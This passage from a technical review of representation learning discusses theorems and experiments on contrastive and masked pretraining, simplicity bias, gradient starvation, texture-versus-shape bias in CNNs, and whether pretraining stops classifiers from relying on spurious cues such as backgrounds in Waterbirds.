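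The more serious difficulty is that the alterations define what counts as content. Flipping or blurring a photograph of a duck on a lake preserves both the duck and the lake, so both are content and the theorem guarantees that the encoder keeps both. A crop that sometimes cuts out the duck would even turn the intended feature into style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in fields like medical imaging for this reason.

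They tested the theory on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, under coloured lights. The table shows how well simple predictors recovered two of the factors from the representation, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Alteration during training | Kind of object | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.99 |
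| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

None of these alterations is meant to change the kind of object, so by the theorem that information should always have been readable in some form. But with crops alone, the encoder kept the background hue and lost most of the information about the object. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made the pairs by re-rendering the scene with different colours, positions or rotations, the score for the kind of object was 1.00 every time.

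The theorem therefore worked when its assumptions held, but ordinary image alterations broke those assumptions. Colour distortion, for example, produces colour combinations that never occur in the original pictures, so an encoder can match the copies by properties the theory leaves out. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible encoder, but training may not find it.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) studies when a contrastive encoder recovers all the factors up to a rotation or reflection, h(z) = Az, so that any linear function of the factors stays linear in the representation. The crucial requirement, called the diversity condition, is that an image's partner could come from anywhere in the range of factors. Nearby partners may be much more likely, but every partner in that range must be possible. If the factors are also spread evenly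 over a sphere, and the probability that an image with factors z has a partner with factors z̃ is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃) for some positive κ, then every encoder that minimises the loss recovers the factors in this way.

Ordinary alterations such as cropping and recolouring violate the condition because they cannot turn a photograph of a duck into one of a gull. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that when the condition is violated, an encoder that distorts the factors can have a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. Correcting the loss for the missing partners makes the encoders that preserve the factors optimal again, but some that distort them are also optimal.

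No choice of alterations can meet the conditions of both theorems. To isolate the content, the content must stay the same between copies, but to recover every factor in a readable form, every factor must be able to change, including the bird's species.

### Predicting what has been hidden

Another theorem covers spurious features in masked prediction, although only for text. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) considers a word that usually goes with a certain label but doesn't define it, in a sentence whose other words fully determine the label. A model pretrained to fill in hidden words can estimate Π, the probability of each possible word in that word's position given the rest of the sentence.

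Chiang proved that Π carries at least as much information about the label as the spurious word does. Once Π is known, the word adds no information about the rest of the sentence, and so none about the label. Chiang also proved that some learning algorithm can learn from Π at least as fast as from the word, which matters because networks tend to rely on whatever is easiest to learn.

In a small artificial version of the problem, where a spurious feature predicted the label 96% of the time, this kind of pretraining cut the average number of training steps a two-layer network needed to reach perfect accuracy from 1,953 to 857. Chiang acknowledges, though, that people usually fine-tune the whole model on complete sentences rather than using Π itself. The model's predictions for other hidden words may also depend on the spurious one.

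That last problem would be worse for images. A masked-image method that hides one patch of a lake usually leaves other patches of the lake visible. The network can predict the hidden patch from these without using the bird, so learning to do this need not bring the intended feature closer to the head.

### Equal loss, unequal features

Most guarantees for contrastive learning apply to any encoder that reaches a low loss, regardless of its architecture or how it was trained. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, constructed a simple case in which a low loss alone doesn't guarantee features that suit the task.

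Each input is a list of *D* numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the label depends only on a weighted sum of the first few. An altered copy keeps those first few numbers and multiplies all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. The alteration changes only numbers that are irrelevant to the label, but these numbers keep their signs, so an encoder can recover their original values exactly and use them to match the copies.

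The table shows the contrastive loss of several encoders and the accuracy of a linear classifier on top of each. Guessing would score 50%.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal encoder, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious encoder, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

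Both hand-made encoders have the lowest possible loss, but one is perfect and the other is useless. Any bound that depends only on the loss and the data must hold for both, so it can't guarantee better accuracy than guessing. Among the trained encoders, the one with the highest loss was the most accurate. A linear encoder can't extract the sign of a number, so it can give the copies matching representations only by using the first few numbers, which are the ones that matter. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved the neural network's accuracy by 15 points but barely changed its loss.

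HaoChen and colleagues' bound fails here because no two inputs share an altered copy. Each input is an isolated piece of the graph, so ρ is zero unless the representation has more dimensions than there are inputs. Saunshi and colleagues proved that every analysis that ignores the type of network fails in the same way when altered copies of different inputs don't overlap. They doubt that the copies overlap enough in practice for such analyses to explain why contrastive learning works. In their experiments on images and text, encoders trained with the same alterations and with similar losses performed very differently on target tasks.

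In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) included the network in the analysis. They proved that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This explains how a short representation can work even when the data have far more clusters than the representation has dimensions. It helps only if the clusters that suit the network are the ones the task needs. The linear encoder did well in the artificial example because the label was a linear function of the input, but the labels of bird images are not linear functions of the pixels.

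### A target task inside the pretraining data

In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (2025, revised February 2026), Yang, Zhang and Bottou argue that pretraining with labels doesn't guarantee the features a target task needs, even when the pretraining data include that task, which would seem to be the most favourable case. They compare a network trained directly on the target task with a linear probe on an encoder pretrained on a mixture of tasks, assuming unlimited data for both.

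The counterexample has two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four tasks, P₁ to P₄. Only four kinds of input occur, and the table shows the share of each task's data that each kind makes up. The last column is an example mixture, with 40% of the data from P₁, 10% from P₂, 30% from P₃ and 20% from P₄.

| (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | + | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 32.5% |
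| (−1, 0) | + | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 17.5% |
| (0, +1) | − | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 27.5% |
| (0, −1) | − | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 22.5% |

The four points form a square with opposite corners in the same class, so no linear classifier can separate the classes. The best linear classifier on the mixture gets only the rarest point, (−1, 0), wrong. The rule "answer + if φ₁ is above 1/2" does this without using φ₂. Yang and colleagues argue that standard training favours solutions with few features, so the encoder will learn φ₁ and drop φ₂.

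Now suppose the target task is P₃. With φ₁ alone, the inputs lie on a line. The positive ones are at −1 and +1, each with a quarter of the data, and the negative ones are at 0 with the other half. A linear probe can only cut the line at one point, so it can't separate the middle from both ends. The best it can do is misclassify one end, for an error of 25%, even though P₃ made up 30% of the pretraining data. A network trained directly on P₃ would learn φ₂ and make no errors, because the negative inputs have φ₂ = 1 and the positive ones have φ₂ = 0.

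A nonlinear head could solve the problem without φ₂. The rule "answer + if φ₁ is above 1/2 or below −1/2" is correct on all four points, so it solves P₃, P₄ and the whole mixture. The encoder has therefore kept the information the task requires, but in a form that a linear probe can't use. This also undermines one of the paper's premises. Yang and colleagues restrict their argument to networks that still make some errors after pretraining, because they argue that a network with no errors on the mixture would have learned every feature. But a network with a nonlinear head can reach zero errors using only φ₁.

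Their answer is that fine-tuning is effectively linear too. If the target dataset is small, they argue, the weights stay close to their pretrained values w₀, and a first-order approximation describes the fine-tuned network:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Σⱼ (wⱼ − w₀ⱼ) · ∂f/∂wⱼ(x; w₀)

Fine-tuning then amounts to fitting a linear probe on the gradients ∂f/∂wⱼ. Yang and colleagues suppose that the same square pattern can occur among these gradient features, in which case there is no nonlinear head to compensate for the encoder.

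This answer is weaker than the counterexample. The approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and a long run on a large target dataset can move them much further. The answer also requires the missing feature to be absent from the gradients, which doesn't follow from its absence from the representation. Suppose φ₂ affects the output only through a term *v*φ₂, and pretraining has set the weight *v* to zero. The gradient of the output with respect to *v* is φ₂, so fine-tuning can recover the feature even under the linear approximation. If the term is *uv*φ₂ and both weights are zero, both gradients are zero and fine-tuning can't recover it. Recovery therefore depends on how completely pretraining has removed the feature, which the counterexample doesn't establish.

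A real network also has far more gradient features than the example. ResNet-50 has one for each weight, and by Cover's count, that many features in general position could fit any labeling of a few thousand target images. If pretraining has left out something important, the network could still fit the training set but would make errors on new images.

The counterexample refutes the general claim that a linear probe on a pretrained encoder must match direct training whenever the pretraining data include the target task. Yang and colleagues rely on experiments to support the further claim that real encoders lose useful features in this way. In some of these experiments, joining the features of several separately trained encoders improved transfer.

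## Why do networks learn some features and neglect others?

The counterexample of Yang, Zhang and Bottou depends on the claim that networks keep a few features and drop the rest during training. Networks do this in many experiments with artificial data. They usually keep the feature that is easiest to learn, even when another predicts the answer better.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Both strategies would fit the book perfectly, but following the arrows would fail on a board without them.

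Many papers call a feature like the arrow a shortcut. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, take the term from a 2020 paper by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. A shortcut in this sense is a spurious feature that may be enough on its own to solve the training task. Following the arrows is harmful only because a network that gets every move right this way has no errors left from which to learn chess.

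### Simplicity bias

Testing whether networks favour easy features requires a definition of "easy". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. If all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, a single cut separates them. In what they call a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts.

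Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which perfectly predicted the label on its own. After training a network, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. When they removed the linear feature from the training data, the same kind of network learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

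They found the same pattern with images. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the vehicles made no difference, although one architecture could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues also proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer, for particular starting weights and training settings. Their data have a linear feature with values −1 and +1, a 3-slab feature with values −1, 0 and +1, and *d* − 2 columns of random noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear feature are at least about √*d* times as large as those on the slab feature, which have barely changed from their random starting values.

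A rough calculation suggests why. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and suppose the slab feature is 0 for one class and −1 or +1, equally often, for the other. The average of label times feature is then 1 for the linear feature but 0 for the slab feature, because the −1s and +1s cancel. Early in training, when the network's output is still close to a linear function of its inputs, training therefore quickly increases the network's use of the linear feature and barely changes its use of the slab feature. By the time the network could use the slab feature, it has already removed most of the error with the linear one.

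The preference can also reduce accuracy on new data like the training data. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while every 7-slab feature still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. Most networks fitted over 99% of the training examples, so they had presumably memorised the exceptions instead of learning a 7-slab feature.

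Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't help on the noisy data either. Barsbey and colleagues, however, found that large learning rates made networks rely more on core features across many datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. One of their datasets is a ten-class version of the digit-and-vehicle pictures, in which the digit is misleading in 10% of the training images. They attribute much of the effect to such exceptions, because a network trained with a large learning rate gets them wrong with high confidence, which produces a large error to learn from. Shah and colleagues' original pictures had no exceptions, but their noisy data did, so exceptions and a well-chosen learning rate aren't always enough.

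Most of this evidence comes from artificial data because the separate features of a real photograph are hard to identify. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about earlier work and defines simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in real photographs tend to be the simple ones. This is plausible for a photograph of a duck in front of a lake, because the lake covers more of the picture than the duck's beak and has a more uniform colour.

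### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Pezeshki and colleagues explain the same preference through the loss function. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss on one example is

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where *m* is the network's score for the correct class, positive when the answer is right. The example pushes the score up with a force of 1 / (1 + eᵐ), which is also the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. At *m* = 0 the force is 0.5, and at *m* = 4 it is only 0.018. Once one feature has raised the score to 4, the example therefore contributes about 28 times less to learning any other feature.

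A linear classifier can rely less on one feature because another has larger values, even when both predict the label perfectly. Suppose the first feature is +*s* or −*s*, the second is +1 or −1, and both always have the same sign as the label. If the weights start at zero, each gradient step changes the first weight *s* times as much as the second, so the first feature contributes *s*² times as much to the score. If training stops when the score reaches 4, the second feature has contributed 4 / (*s*² + 1). That is 0.4 when *s* = 3, compared with 4 if the first feature had been absent. The same thing can happen in a linear probe on a frozen encoder, because the probe is also a linear classifier.

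*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which features that occur in most examples of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues give a more general definition. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i* in the training data, and *z*ⱼ* the trained network's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

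d*z*ⱼ* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that when two features overlap slightly across the training examples, strengthening the stronger one weakens the network's response to the other. The proof assumes two classes, training with cross-entropy and weight decay, and a network whose weights stay close to their starting values.

They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores instead of large weights. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes. They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, even a perfect digit classifier would score 75%.

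On the test images, a network trained the ordinary way reached 23.7% accuracy, one trained with the spectral decoupling penalty reached 68.4%, and one trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, the first two networks both scored 9.4%, which shows that both had learned the misleading colour. The network trained with the penalty was less confident about the colour, so its response to the digit could outweigh its response to the colour.

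That is good evidence that the easy feature had been limiting how well the network learned the harder one. It is weaker evidence that the penalty is a practical remedy, because Pezeshki and colleagues chose the training settings using the test conditions. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. But its settings were tuned separately for blond and dark hair, so part of the gain may have come from correcting for the shortage of blonds rather than reducing the influence of gender.

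The penalty would not help in the linear example above either. The two features have the same sign on every example, so the penalty would keep the scores small without changing the ratio between the weights. To learn which feature to rely on, a network needs examples where the two features point to different labels.

Starvation can also be useful. If the strongest feature in the training data is just as reliable in later use, neglecting weaker ones may protect the network from fitting noise.

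### What training strengthens and what it suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen studied how this competition affects the representation itself. They generated 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on subsets of these images. They then used linear probes to measure how easily each feature could be read from the networks' representations.

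Linear classifiers could read much of the information from both networks before any training, when the weights were still random. They identified colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately, though still well above chance. In a second dataset, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear classifier on an untrained AlexNet could identify either letter over 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

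Training a network to classify images by one feature made that feature easier to decode and the others harder, although they stayed above chance. When two features predicted the label equally well, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The feature that was harder to decode sometimes became even less decodable than before training, even though it predicted every label.

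In some runs, one feature determined the label and another only correlated with it. After training, the correlated feature was generally as easy to read from the network as before, or harder. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the two features matched in 90% of images.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits encoded a feature that a linear classifier could detect, and the other 16 encoded one that required a nonlinear calculation. The harder feature always predicted 90% of labels, but the networks relied more on the easier one even when it predicted only 80%.

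The harder feature was then also difficult to recover from the representation, even with nonlinear classifiers, although the individual zeros and ones it combines could still be recovered fairly well. If pretraining on ImageNet does this to a feature, a network may have to learn the combination again from the little data available for a new task.

### How much a label can teach

In supervised pretraining, the labels set a limit on how many features the network has reason to learn. Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, define the signal for learning feature *f*ₖ, after the network has learned the first *k* − 1, as

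signal(*f*ₖ) = I(Y; *f*ₖ | *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ₋₁)

This is how many bits the new feature removes from the remaining uncertainty about the label *Y*. The signals of all the features add up to at most the label's entropy, H(Y). For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If a network had to learn 100 features, at least one of them would have a signal of 0.1 bits or less. The limit would rise with more detailed labels but not with more photographs.

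Song and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits. They trained a network to name the left digit, then measured how well a linear probe could read the right one. In some versions, the right digit tended to match the left, so it helped predict the label. Making the left digit clearer lowered the probe's accuracy on the right one, even though the right digit's relation to the label had not changed. Across the versions, the calculated signal correlated with the final accuracy at 0.92. Each digit passed through its own set of weights, so the two competed only to reduce the same error, not for space in the network.

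When the two digits were unrelated, training the network to identify the left digit made the right digit harder to identify. A classifier identified the right digit with 67.9% accuracy from the trained network, compared with 84.3% from the same network with random weights.

The 10-bit limit applies to what training on ImageNet labels encourages a network to learn, not to all the information in its representation. A random network already passes on a great deal of information about the image, and training doesn't erase everything unrelated to the labels. The limit also depends on the order of learning, because two features that carry the same information can both improve if the network learns them at the same time.

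### Texture or shape?

If predicting labels requires so little information, a network might be able to do it from local detail and ignore an object's overall shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, concluded that convolutional networks (CNNs) such as ResNet-50 do roughly this. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories and had both people and networks classify them.

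Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. For three other ImageNet networks, the share was between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that combine evidence from small image patches but cannot use how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct ImageNet category was among the network's top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so local detail is enough to classify much of ImageNet.

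They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, so the architecture can learn to use shape when the data require it.

The benefits of relying more on shape are less clear. A network trained on both the original and repainted versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned on the original, scored 75.1 at detecting objects in photographs, compared with 70.7 for the ordinary network. But the network trained only on repainted pictures scored 70.6, so greater reliance on shape was not enough to improve object detection. Some of the first network's gain may have come from the greater variety of its training pictures.

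Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spreads the texture over the background, which gives it more area than the object's shape. The human participants also answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

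Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 or a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt large-scale or local shape. They smoothed fine detail to reduce texture and converted the pictures to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
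|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A network that relied only on texture should do well on shuffled pictures, because shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact. But the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on them, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the texture claim. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.

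The columns aren't directly comparable, however, because by the paper's measures the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges that a network has never seen. Comparing people and networks within a column is safer. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost about 2%. So the network may well depend on texture more than people do, as Geirhos and colleagues argued, even if it doesn't depend on texture more than on shape.

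*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with the repainted pictures. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet category, they named the shape in only 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%. The ratio of shape to texture answers leaves out the other three quarters of the pictures. It is also the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%. People had trouble with the pictures too, and often disagreed about which textures they showed.

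Kim and colleagues made a new set of pictures that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. On these, 49% of ResNet-50's responses favoured texture, compared with 77% on the repainted pictures. Three ResNet-50 networks pretrained without labels favoured shape more than the ordinary one did, a difference that did not appear on the repainted pictures.

Since each new picture shows only one cue, the pictures measure what a network can recognise. They don't show which cue would decide its answer when the two disagree, which matters for a duck against the wrong background. Kim and colleagues also found that, among 32 differently trained ResNet-50 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to recognise both shapes and textures better, so competition between features doesn't always leave a network with only one.

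Shape is also not the intended feature for every task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks directly on other kinds of images, those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture. A medical diagnosis may depend on the colour of the tissue. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so an encoder that ignored texture would be a poor starting point for mapping farmland.

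### Shortcuts without labels

Contrastive learning uses no labels, but its task can also have shortcuts. A network can match two copies of an image using any feature that the copies share and that differs between images. Thirteen yes-or-no properties are enough to give each of 8,192 images in a batch its own code, because 2¹³ = 8,192. Those 13 bits are only slightly more than the 10 bits of an ImageNet label.

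In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built datasets that let them control these shared features. In one, they added a random number to each photograph as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. Both copies carried the same number, so the network could use it to match them without learning anything about the picture. In another, they laid handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs and varied how many different digits they used. They found that a few bits of an easy shared feature could suppress other features or even prevent the network from learning them.

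Having several objects in one picture doesn't always cause this problem. Chen, Luo and Li pretrained SimCLR on pictures with between one and 16 handwritten digits of equal size, then tested how well a linear classifier could read a single digit. Accuracy was about 99% whether each training picture had one digit or eight. But when one digit was much larger than another, the larger one suppressed learning of the smaller. The lake around a distant bird may similarly make the bird harder to learn.

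Altering the copies can remove a shortcut, as colour distortion does for colour, but only if someone knows which feature to remove. The crops and colour changes left the random numbers intact.

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson and colleagues (2021) formally define an encoder as suppressing a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. They prove that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible contrastive loss. The useless encoder that Saunshi and colleagues constructed by hand did the same.

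The features an encoder learns also depend on what the wrong candidates have in common. If every candidate has the same shape, the encoder can't identify the partner by shape and has to use something else, such as colour. Similarly, if every bird in a batch were photographed against the same lake, the encoder couldn't use the lake and would have to rely on differences elsewhere in the images, perhaps between the birds.

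A setting called the temperature, τ, partly controls this. The standard loss for a representation *z* with partner *z*⁺ is

−log [exp(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*z*, *z*ₖ)/τ)]

where sim measures similarity and the sum covers all the candidates. Suppose two wrong candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the original. With τ = 1, the closer one counts about 1.5 times as much in the sum. With τ = 0.1, it counts about 55 times as much. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on wrong candidates that already look alike to the encoder, which the features it has learned so far don't separate well.

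According to *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), two groups, including Robinson and colleagues, found that the temperature changes which features an encoder learns and which it suppresses. This is a trade-off, so there may be no temperature at which the encoder learns every feature.

Robinson and colleagues also proposed changing the representations during training to remove whatever currently separates the partner from the wrong candidates, so that the encoder has to find another difference. Unlike altering the images, this doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance. But *Learning the Unlearned* objects that the method doesn't ensure that the encoder keeps the features it had already learned well. The paper proposes learning features in stages and preserving the earlier ones. Neither approach identifies which features a later task will need.

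Methods that reconstruct the picture can reduce the competition because one feature isn't enough to rebuild the whole picture. Song and colleagues found this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training, a linear classifier could identify the right-hand digit from the autoencoder's representation with 90.0% accuracy, up from 82.2% before training. Training a network to name only the left digit had made the right one harder to identify.

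Masked-image methods also use the picture as the target, so they may share some of this advantage. But Song and colleagues used two digits of the same size, while the contents of most photographs are less evenly sized. When a method averages its error over pixels, a lake that fills nine tenths of a picture can account for most of the loss, and learning the details that distinguish one bird from another may reduce the loss only slightly.

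## Does pretraining stop a classifier from relying on misleading cues in the new data?

Engineers often have to adapt an encoder to photographs in which something irrelevant predicts the answer, as the lake does in Waterbirds. Pretraining usually isn't enough to stop the classifier from relying on such a cue, even though an encoder trained on millions of varied photographs has had many chances to learn about birds and lakes separately. The network that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds started from pretrained weights and still misclassified 40% of the images in its worst group.

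Such a failure could occur because the encoder represents birds poorly, or because training on the new photographs teaches the classifier to rely on the lake, which may happen even when the encoder represents the bird well. Most of the evidence on Waterbirds supports the second explanation.

### What the starting weights can change

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a result about logistic regression, the kind of linear classifier that most linear probes use. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, it minimises

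L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

where the sum covers the training examples. In this simple setting, pretraining matters only because it supplies the weights w_init from which training starts.

Each step of gradient descent adds to the weights a small multiple of

Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can change the weights only along directions in the subspace that those inputs span. Suppose the target data contain only daytime photographs, and one coordinate of the input is nonzero only in nighttime photographs. That coordinate contributes nothing to the sum, so its weight keeps its pretrained value.

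Inside the subspace, the starting point makes no difference in the end. The loss is strictly convex there and so has a single minimum, w_data, which gradient descent reaches from any start if the step size is suitable. The part of the weights outside the subspace doesn't affect w·x for any training input, so it changes neither the loss nor the steps. The final weights are therefore

w_final = w_data + P w_init

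where P keeps only the part of a vector that is orthogonal to every training input.

For example, suppose the input has three coordinates. The first is the output of a bird detector, +1 or −1, which agrees with the label on 90% of images. The second is the background, a spurious feature that is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 95% of images. The third is the night coordinate, which is always 0 in the training data. If the two classes are equally common and the detector's errors are unrelated to the background, the best weights for the first two coordinates are log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94.

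Training that starts from (5, 0, 1), which ignores the background, ends at (2.20, 2.94, 1). Training that starts from zero ends at (2.20, 2.94, 0). Both classifiers follow the background whenever it conflicts with the bird, and they differ only at night. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take from the theorem the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the target data, but doesn't correct biases within those data.

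The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum, a condition that many fine-tuned networks don't meet. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, the loss has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it further.

A more important limit is that the theorem assumes fixed inputs *x*, while pretraining an encoder is mainly meant to change them. If a better encoder supplied a bird detector that agreed with the label on 99% of images, the detector's weight would be log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.60, and the classifier would rely mainly on the bird. The theorem therefore shows that a better starting point for the head gives no lasting help, but better features could still help.

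### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

More accurate networks tend to do better on unfamiliar images too, so a test of the rule on real networks has to separate the benefit of pretraining from general accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness. They take many networks trained from scratch and fit a line that predicts accuracy on the changed data from accuracy on ordinary test data:

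Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary data) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the value below which that proportion of a standard bell curve lies, which makes the relation closer to a straight line. A network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy the line predicts. If networks that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 60% on sketches, a pretrained network that scores 80% on photographs and 67% on sketches has an effective robustness of 7 percentage points.

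For ImageNet, they fitted the line to 78 networks trained from scratch and then measured 55 networks pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion weights and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on sketches of ImageNet's categories, but none exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set of photographs much like the originals.

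The ImageNet-V2 result shows that scale alone doesn't fix every drop in accuracy. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the newer photographs may simply be harder, so the result isn't direct evidence about spurious features. They therefore altered ImageNet themselves in four ways, so that they knew exactly what had changed.

| Change | Training images | Test images | New kind of input at test? |
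|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | all have a random tint | no |
| Label shift | half of the classes are much rarer than the others | the rare classes become the common ones | no |
| Unseen tint | no tint | random tint | yes |
| Flip | upright | upside down | yes |

They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, on each version. Effective robustness was close to zero for the spurious tint and the label shift, and substantial for the unseen tint and the flip. The theorem would predict this pattern, although training all the weights of a deep network is well outside its assumptions.

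They found the same pattern when they sorted real test images by how likely each was to have come from ImageNet. On sketches and on a collection of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, pretraining helped more with the images that looked least like ImageNet.

They also found an exception to the rule. When they started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which CLIP builds from the class names, and fine-tuned it only slightly, the network kept substantial effective robustness even to the spurious tint. But it was less accurate on both the ordinary and the changed images. The formula describes the end of training, so a network that fine-tuning has barely changed can still benefit from a good starting point.

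The other exception is closer to Waterbirds. In the main test, half of the training images had a random tint, so the network had many examples that broke the link between tint and class. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues cut that share to 10%, the pretrained networks had some effective robustness. They suggest that pretraining helps a network generalise from a few such examples, and they cite a similar argument about language models. Only 5% of the training images in Waterbirds break the link between background and class, so pretraining may help somewhat more there than in the main test, though clearly not enough to solve the problem.

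### Does the choice of encoder matter?

If better features can reduce reliance on the background, different encoders should perform differently on Waterbirds. Karthik, Wu and colleagues tested this with two ResNet-18 networks (*Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning*, 2021). They pretrained one on ImageNet's labels and the other with a contrastive method, both for 200 passes through the same images with the same augmentations. They then froze both networks and fitted linear classifiers on their features.

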